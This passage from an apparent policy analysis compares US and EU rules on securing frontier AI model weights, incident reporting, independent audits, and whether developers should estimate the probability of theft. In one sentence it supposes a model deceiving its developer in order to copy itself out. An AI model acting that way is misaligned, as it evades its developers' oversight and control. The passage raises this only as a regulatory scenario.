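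The American laws are much narrower. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to describe its approach to securing unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum standard for that security, and it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes smaller models however capable they are. The developer can redact details to protect its cybersecurity but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

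The larger gap is in reporting. If a spy stole the weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet California's condition for stolen weights. If a model deceived its developer to copy itself out, that might be reportable under another part of the definition, but a quiet theft by a person probably wouldn't be. California will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents from 2027, but the absence of weight thefts from them will be almost no evidence that none occurred.

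According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to report compromised weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's condition instead. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

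The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires both the framework and a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only audit requirement in any US AI law, although a federal discussion draft would have the government license organisations to carry out similar audits.

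The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements and assesses its internal controls. If the framework is designed to stop only criminals, a clean audit shows only that the developer did what it promised about criminals. Readers should check what the published report covered before taking comfort from it, as they would with a red-team result.

None of these rules on weights, frameworks and incident reports requires an estimate of the chance of theft. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, such as a biological attack, and lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of such risks. But companies can give the probability in words, such as "unlikely", which is the Code's own example.

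The rules don't mention outages either. The Code does require a safety margin that allows for protections being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and a power failure can deactivate a protection. A careful company could read that as a reason to plan for outages, but it could also comply without testing whether its locks work during a power failure.

### Should regulators require a probability?

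One reason to require developers to estimate risk is that the international guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A developer that describes only its controls therefore leaves out half of the subject. Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state publicly how much risk they consider acceptable. A company that doesn't do so still makes that choice through the protections it buys, but outsiders can't examine it. If the limit is public, everyone can also see whether the company later relaxes it. A required estimate would also force developers to say which attackers and conditions they had considered, which might be more useful than the number itself. Insurers could use the estimate too, and the Federation of American Scientists lists insurance among the ways to make companies invest more in security.

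The case against a legal requirement is that the number would be easy to manipulate and almost impossible to check. The invented developer could report 1.6% by assuming one attempt a year, or 14.5% by assuming ten, with the same defences. A regulator that compared two companies' figures might be comparing their guesses about foreign intelligence services. Companies would have a strong incentive to guess low, and an honest one would look worse than its rivals. A published breakdown could also show attackers which layer is weakest. Experts don't yet agree on how to make these estimates, so a legal requirement might lock in a bad method.

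These objections are strong against a single public figure, and requiring one now would probably do more harm than good. They are weaker against a confidential estimate that assumes the attacker already has a foothold. A regulator could specify the attacker and ask for the chance of theft in normal operation and during an outage. For the invented developer, the answers would be 2.1% and 9%. Neither depends on how many attacks occur, and the difference between them would show how much the defences rely on the power staying on. Intelligence agencies could separately estimate how often states attack, which they probably know more about than any company does.

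A regulator could also test such an answer. One year's events could not show that 6.1% was wrong, but tests of the per-foothold estimate could provide evidence against it. Suppose the developer reported 2.1% per foothold, and equally capable testers who started from a foothold got the fake weights out in three of ten attempts. If 2.1% were correct, the chance of at least three successes would be about one in 1,000.
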